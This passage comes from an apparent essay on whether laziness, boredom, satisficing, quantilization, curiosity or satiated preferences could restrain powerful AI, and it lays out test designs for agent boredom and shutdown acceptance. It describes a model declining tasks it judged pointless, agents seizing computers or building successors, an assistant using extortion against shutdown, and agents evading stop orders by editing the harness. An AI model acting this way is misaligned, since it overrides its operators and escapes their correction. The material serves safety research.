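Eleos also found that the model tended to avoid a kind of work that one version of it had called "corporate positivity-speak". The model did these tasks without protest when instructed, but declined many of them when told that the user didn't care whether they got done. It did not do this with other mundane tasks, which suggests that dullness was not the reason. The model may object to insincere writing in particular, or see little point in it when nobody wants it.

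### A test that varies only repetition

To test for boredom, a designer needs two kinds of work that differ in repetitiveness but not in difficulty or length. The invoice job can provide both:

1. Prepare 20 kinds of invoice with different layouts and errors, and many examples of each. Have fresh agents check single invoices, and keep kinds that have similar success rates and take a similar number of tokens.
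2. Build two records of 100 correctly checked invoices, one containing a single kind and the other containing five of each kind. Give them the same number of tokens and tool calls.
3. Change the kind used in the repetitive record from run to run, so that every kind appears equally often in both conditions overall.
4. Have the agent continue from one of the records with the same 20 unchecked invoices. These should be of the kind in the repetitive record, so that they are more familiar in one condition than in the other.
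5. Provide a "stop and report" command and two harmless folders that have nothing to do with the job. One folder contains material the agent has already seen, and the other contains new material.
6. Record when the agent stops checking invoices, what it does instead, and how accurate its work was until then.

The prompt should state that every invoice needs checking and shouldn't mention exploration, initiative or variety. Otherwise the agent might reasonably decide that more of the same invoices are duplicates, or that the company would welcome a different project. The main result is

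effect of repetition = P(leaves after repetitive work) − P(leaves after varied work)

If the true rates are 20% and 10%, about 200 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Two extra conditions help to identify the cause. In one, the harness repeats the original instructions just before the unchecked invoices. In the other, the unchecked invoices are of a kind that appears in neither record. The explanations make roughly these predictions:

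| Cause of leaving | Repetitive compared with varied work | With a reminder | With a new kind of invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | More leaving | Little change | Less leaving after repetitive work |
| Imitation of the record | No more leaving, perhaps less | Little change | Little change |
| Forgetting the task | Little difference | Less leaving | Little change |

Imitation should work against boredom in this test, because the repetitive record contains 100 nearly identical examples of continuing the task. To see how strong imitation is, the designer can add a record in which an earlier agent abandons the invoices halfway through. To check for forgetting, the harness can copy the conversation and prompt the agent in the copy to state its task, as in the broken-search study.

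The designer also needs to check separately for reward-seeking. Using the method of Højmark and colleagues, they could train one copy of the model on documents in which graders reward variety and users want steady work, and another on documents with those preferences swapped. If the first copy leaves the repetitive invoices early and the second doesn't, the model's beliefs about the grader explain the behavior better than its familiarity with the task does.

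What the agent does after leaving matters as much as how often it leaves. If it mostly opens the folder of new material, repetition has made it seek novelty, and a real deployment would need to limit its access to distractions. If it mostly uses "stop and report", repetition has made it give up, and the company gets less work done but knows which invoices still need checking.

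## Whether these drives would restrain a highly capable AI

If an agent gets bored and stops processing invoices, its operator can notice and correct it. A highly capable AI might be able to prevent the correction, and might have reason to, because money, computing power and freedom from interference would help it with almost any goal. Some people therefore hope that a drive to do less, lose interest or feel satisfied would keep such an AI from seeking power. Nobody can yet test this on an AI that could overpower its developers, so the debate is based on arguments, a few theorems and some small experiments.

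### An agent that minds effort

*Laziness in AI*, a forum post, makes the simplest case for laziness as a restraint. Lazy people don't try to take over the world, but they are often willing to answer a question. The post suggests penalising an AI heavily for hard work. Half of its utility, the score it tries to maximise, would depend on staying below a work limit for the next hour, half of the rest on the following hour, and so on. Taken literally, this scheme leaves no utility for the task, because the shares add up to 1, so a designer would have to reserve some.

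A more practical version subtracts a cost for effort:

score = task value − c × effort

Suppose a modest plan scores 0.9 and takes 1 unit of effort, while a plan that first seizes extra computers scores 1 and takes 50 units. With no penalty for effort, the AI prefers to seize the computers. With a penalty of c = 0.01 per unit, the modest plan scores 0.89 and the other scores 0.5. The AI doesn't need good values to choose the modest plan, because the other plan's gain of 0.1 is smaller than its added effort penalty of 0.49.

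Replies to the post suggest measuring effort by the energy a plan would use or the computation needed to work it out. An AI that wanted to see smiles might then speak kindly to people instead of wiring up their facial muscles. But effort is a poor measure of harm. Deleting a company's records takes less energy than sorting them, and ramming a locked door may take a robot less effort than looking for someone with a key.

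*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes two further arguments. The first is that a more capable agent achieves more with the same effort. If both plans in the example took one twenty-fifth of the effort, the modest plan would score 0.8996 and seizing computers would score higher, at 0.98. The designers could restore the old ranking by raising c to 0.25, but they would have to know how much less effort the AI now needed.

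The other argument is that a lazy agent may build a hard-working one. If a job takes 1 unit of effort a day for 1,000 days and building a tireless assistant takes 20 units, a lazy agent has a reason to build the assistant. Designers could count the assistant's effort as the agent's own, if they could trace it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an agent with no particular dislike of work might find building an assistant as easy as doing the job.

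They present the rest of their case as prediction. They expect that training an AI not to try too hard would produce only a "surface patch", which wouldn't last once the AI was made capable enough to cure cancer. Their main reason is that pursuing a goal without limit is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pursuing it moderately and never building anything that pursues it harder. They also expect companies to avoid such training because persistent agents are more profitable.

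Current evidence on this is only indirect. The budget predictions that Lin and colleagues trained transferred poorly to new tasks, so learned restraint may be narrow too. Claude's "context anxiety" largely disappeared in a later version, though Anthropic had no reason to preserve it. However, strong models differed greatly in how hard they pushed for the impossible refund.

A more direct test would be to train a model to use modest effort, then continue RL on harder tasks and measure whether its effort stays modest. The test should also let the model delegate to a more persistent agent, because a model that did little work itself but delegated freely would otherwise look restrained.

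### Stopping at good enough

A *satisficing* agent accepts any plan that reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a modest plan that scores 0.9 is good enough, and the agent gains nothing by seizing computers to raise the score to 1. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's power to override an AI hinders whatever goal the AI has, but concedes that a satisficing agent may never take this into account.

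The threshold doesn't rule out the dangerous plan, however, because both plans exceed 0.8. The agent has no reason to prefer the modest one unless something else breaks the tie. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that agents that don't maximise can also tend to keep their options open. They illustrate this with *Pac-Man*, where the player can die at once or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple.

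There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. A maximising agent survives in four of the six. A satisficing agent that picks at random between the two outcomes scoring at least 5 always survives in the two cases where death scores 0 and survives half the time in the other four, so on average it also survives two-thirds of the time. Both agents usually survive because two of the three outcomes require it, and the satisficing threshold doesn't change that.

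The theorem counts possible goals but doesn't account for how likely training is to produce each one. It also applies only if changing the agent's goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. It shows that settling for "good enough" is not a safeguard by itself, but not that a penalty for effort would fail, because a designer who adds one is choosing the goal deliberately.

### Choosing at random from trusted actions

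*Quantilization* deals with the tie by choosing at random from actions that people might plausibly take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea, which Jessica Taylor developed at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A quantilizer works in four steps:

1. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, for example one based on how likely a person would be to take each action.
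2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the top fraction q of the distribution.
4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one with the highest expected utility would in fact cause a disaster. A maximiser would certainly choose it. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 plans, so its chance of disaster is 1%. A person choosing at random from the whole list would have a 0.1% chance.

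This is the worst case. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the general rule that a quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up the results gives

expected harm ≤ baseline harm / q

With q = 0.1, an expected harm of 0.001 can therefore rise to at most 0.01. Taylor proved that quantilization achieves the highest expected utility possible under this kind of limit. A designer can lower q to get better plans, but in the example, q = 0.01 raises the chance of disaster to 10%, and q = 0.001 makes disaster certain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails.

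#### What the bound assumes

The bound assumes that the trusted actions cause little harm on average and that hidden benefits don't mask the harm. Carey shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose the 90% of actions the quantilizer never picks each do 0.1 of good that its utility function leaves out. The top 10% could then average 0.91 of hidden harm, while the average loss across the whole distribution was only 0.001. If hidden benefits have no limit, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

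The bound also applies to only one choice at a time. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, each with a 1% chance under the trusted distribution, or one in a million for all three. If an agent quantilizes each step with q = 0.1, each chance can rise to 10%, making the disaster up to 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizing once over complete plans would limit the increase to a factor of ten.

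Small risks can accumulate over a long deployment too. A reply to *Laziness in AI* describes a hypothetical agent that needs ten steps to build a bomb and has a 0.1% chance of taking the next step with each action. It would finish after 10,000 actions on average, unless someone noticed or undid its progress.

Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, the goal was to make a simulated figure hop forward, but the reward was for leaning forward. An ordinary RL agent learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned by copying the human demonstrations that scored highest on the misleading reward, did better on the real goal than the RL agents in all three tasks.

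Plain imitation, which copies all the demonstrations, often did as well as quantilizers or better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car out of a valley and at video pinball. Pinball was the only one of the three tasks where the theory offered a useful guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated the right distribution, so these results don't contradict the theorem, but they show that its guarantee may not hold for a real system.

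#### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Nobody knows what a trustworthy person would do in every situation, so a designer would probably train a model to imitate people. The bound would then apply to the model's predictions of what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this could fail in unfamiliar situations.

Suppose no trusted person would ever switch off a building's alarms on their first day. An imitator that has never seen a first day can't be sure of this, so it might give the action a probability of 0.1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make an action up to ten times as likely as the imitator does, so it could switch off the alarms 1% of the time. If it worked from the trusted person's real probability, which is zero, it would never switch them off.

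Cohen and colleagues mainly study a related safeguard that developers often use with language models. It lets RL change a model only while the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a base model stays small. If an ideal imitator assigns a 0.1% probability to a plan of pursuing reward by any means, following that plan with certainty produces a total divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, over the agent's whole lifetime. They prove that after a simple, unprecedented event, an agent can get nearly the maximum reward with a similarly limited divergence. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

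They also trained an agent using the language model Mixtral-8x7B as its base. The base model did not readily rule out simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. They call the outcome bad but not catastrophic, and say that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but they had no practical version to test.

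A quantilizer could also build a maximiser. MIRI replies that it would avoid doing so if the trusted distribution made such an action rare. If trusted people would build a maximiser once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would build one at most once in 1,000. But AI developers build optimising programs all the time, so a distribution based on their work may offer little protection. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

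### Getting bored with the goal

A person who had to make tiny titanium cubes forever would get bored and stop. If a superintelligent AI also got bored, it might abandon a pointless goal before doing much damage. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI won't experience boredom by default and that, if it did, it would find different things boring than people do.

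Their reply is right about the default, but designers can build boredom in, as Schmidhuber did in 1991. An agent that gets bored with one way of making cubes, however, will look for another. Boredom stops production only if it lowers the value the agent places on the cubes themselves, and a designer who could build that reliably could probably choose a better goal instead.

Built-in boredom may also become less useful as an agent improves. Early in training, it pushes the agent away from activities whose value the agent can't yet judge. An experienced agent can work out whether looking for a better method is worth the time, so a designer interested only in performance might let the drive fade to zero. The cube-maker might then spend its first year comparing methods and use the best one for centuries. A designer could keep the drive for safety, but the drive would then have to make the agent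 abandon work the agent had correctly judged to be productive.

Elpidorou (2020), in *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, fears that boredom would make a capable AI more dangerous. The argument has two premises:

1. Autonomous learning machines are likely to have something like boredom, because without it they would get stuck in unsatisfactory situations. Elpidorou defines boredom by its function, as an alarm that the present situation is unsatisfactory and a push to do something else, so any machine with this function has boredom.
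2. Bored people sometimes do terrible things, so there is reason to worry about what bored machines would do. Elpidorou's examples include people who set forests on fire, stole a tank or gave themselves electric shocks.

A confined superintelligent AI might therefore also need entertainment. Elpidorou treats boredom in future machines as a possible danger to prepare for, not as a certainty.

The second premise is weaker than the first. By Elpidorou's own account, the push is neither good nor bad in itself. It makes an agent leave, but the agent's other motives and the available alternatives determine where it goes. Someone who sets a forest on fire out of boredom presumably finds fire exciting, which a machine might not. Still, the argument gives designers a good reason not to assume that an agent with a novelty reward will do nothing when locked in an empty environment, since it might tamper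 with the lock if nothing else there is as novel.

### Curiosity about people

In 2023, Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safeguard at his AI company, xAI. He argued that a "maximally curious" AI would want to understand the universe, and would want to keep humanity because humanity makes the universe more interesting. Musk also thought this would avoid having to decide whose morality to program into the AI. The argument has some force, because an AI that destroyed humanity would lose a source of information it might never be able to replace.

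Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that an AI's curiosity about humans might not protect them, since scientists are curious about fruit flies and the flies are usually harmed. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also replace real people with simulated ones because studying them would take fewer resources.

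The AI's interest could also run out once it had learned most of what humanity could teach it. A reward that never faded would avoid this, but it could keep the AI watching something random instead.

In one of Alexander's examples, a version of the noisy-TV problem, a curious AI might replace people with random noise, because noise is more complex than people by some definitions. Another AI might learn to value complete knowledge of the solar system and find that an empty one is easiest to know completely. Either AI could behave well in training by exploring ruins and distant moons, so its developers wouldn't know which kind of curiosity it had learned.

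In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI could investigate the world because doing so was useful, without valuing curiosity for its own sake. They add that even if it did value fascinating things, it could probably build something more fascinating than people, using the matter and energy that people need. How likely this is depends on what the AI learned to find interesting, which nobody can currently specify very precisely.

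*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* cites xAI's chatbot Grok as evidence of that difficulty. After xAI instructed it not to avoid well-supported but politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode shows that instructions can have unintended results, but it provides little evidence about curiosity because the instruction concerned which opinions to express, not what to investigate.

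Exploration thorough enough to meet the guarantee that Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied would also endanger the AI itself.

### Satisfying cheap preferences

A developer could also try to remove the motive for misbehaviour by giving the AI what it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes this for wants that take few resources to satisfy. For example, if training has left an AI wanting high scores from its grader, the developers could guarantee it a high score as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. They could also add a small bonus for good work.

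The post compares this to hunger. Wanting food doesn't make someone a bad person, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. A society therefore benefits from letting people get food honestly.

The developers would decide how much to give by offering the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of whatever it wants most among the things they can easily provide. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent. Suppose the AI then values the guaranteed reward at 0.99, being caught in a takeover attempt at 0, and succeeding at 1. If it is 90% sure that the developers will keep their promise, cooperating is worth about 0.89, so an attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 89%. If the AI expected just 0.3 from cooperating, any chance above 30% would be enough.

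This calculation covers only wants that are easy to satisfy. An AI that also wanted lasting power might have more reason to pursue it once its other wants were satisfied. The post acknowledges this and says the method would not restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. The method would mainly be useful for earlier models that mostly want to help but do sloppy or dishonest work to get a good score.

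Finding out what an AI wants is another obstacle. The post describes offering Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of something else it wanted. In one trial the model reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it declined both options. It generally denied having preferences of this kind. Two trials can't show whether the denial was accurate, or whether the model thought admitting to such preferences would look bad.

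Satisfaction could also make an AI less persistent. The post suggests that a desire for reward may keep a model working after its code has failed the tests ten times. If its reward were guaranteed, the model might stop early. Developers could train it to keep trying, but this might also make it harder to satisfy.

Being satisfied is different from giving up. An agent that gives up on a locked door may value getting through as much as ever but expect to fail, so it may try again if someone offers it a stolen key. A satisfied agent has less to gain from the key, but it might keep trying the handle in order to help. On an impossible programming task, a guaranteed score would remove one reason to fake a solution, while a stop command would give the agent an honest way to end the run. Testing the guaranteed score and the stop command separately and together would show whether they reduce different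 kinds of cheating.

### Quitting and accepting shutdown

An agent with a well-designed give-up drive quits when it expects to gain more by stopping than by continuing. But people most need to be able to stop an agent when they think it should stop and it expects to gain more by continuing. Suppose an agent values continuing at 0.8 and stopping at 0.3, and its operator sees that it is damaging something and tells it to stop. The give-up drive gives the agent no reason to obey. Even if a penalty for ignoring the order lowers the value of continuing by 0.1, to 0.7, the agent still expects to gain more by continuing.

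These drives could lead an agent to obey the order, but only when obeying suited it. In this example a lazy agent would obey if the effort penalty for evasion were above 0.5, but a more capable agent might find evasion easier. A satisficing agent would have no reason to resist once it had reached its threshold, but an operator may need to stop it before then. A satisfied agent might obey to protect its guaranteed reward, for as long as it trusted the developers to provide it.

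Accepting shutdown is a separate property. An agent that has it stops because it was ordered to, even if it would rather continue. Alexander similarly compares an AI that follows orders with one driven only by curiosity. If the first does something terrible while exploring, its owner can tell it to stop, but the owner of the second has no such control, however quickly that AI gets bored.

Lawfare describes a test in which an AI assistant managing a company's email resorted to extortion when it faced shutdown. The scenario was artificial and doesn't show how often a deployed model would do this. But watching the same assistant quit hopeless tasks would not have revealed the problem, because an agent that quits a hopeless task gets the outcome it prefers.

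An agent that is bad at giving up can also be easy to interrupt. It might try a broken tool hundreds of times but stop the first time its operator asks. That agent wastes money, but its operator can correct it. An agent that quits sensibly but resists interruption is more dangerous, and it would score better on most of the tests of persistence.

A designer should therefore test separately whether the agent accepts being shut down. The test should run in a simulation, on a solvable task that is going well, so that the agent has a reason to continue. Partway through, an authorised person tells the agent to stop, but it has some way to delay or avoid stopping, such as editing the script that ends the run or copying its work to another agent. The test should vary how close the agent is to finishing and how easy the order is to evade, because an agent that obeys only when evasion is difficult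 has not accepted being stopped. A limit in the harness can end the run whatever the agent prefers, but only while the agent cannot change the harness.
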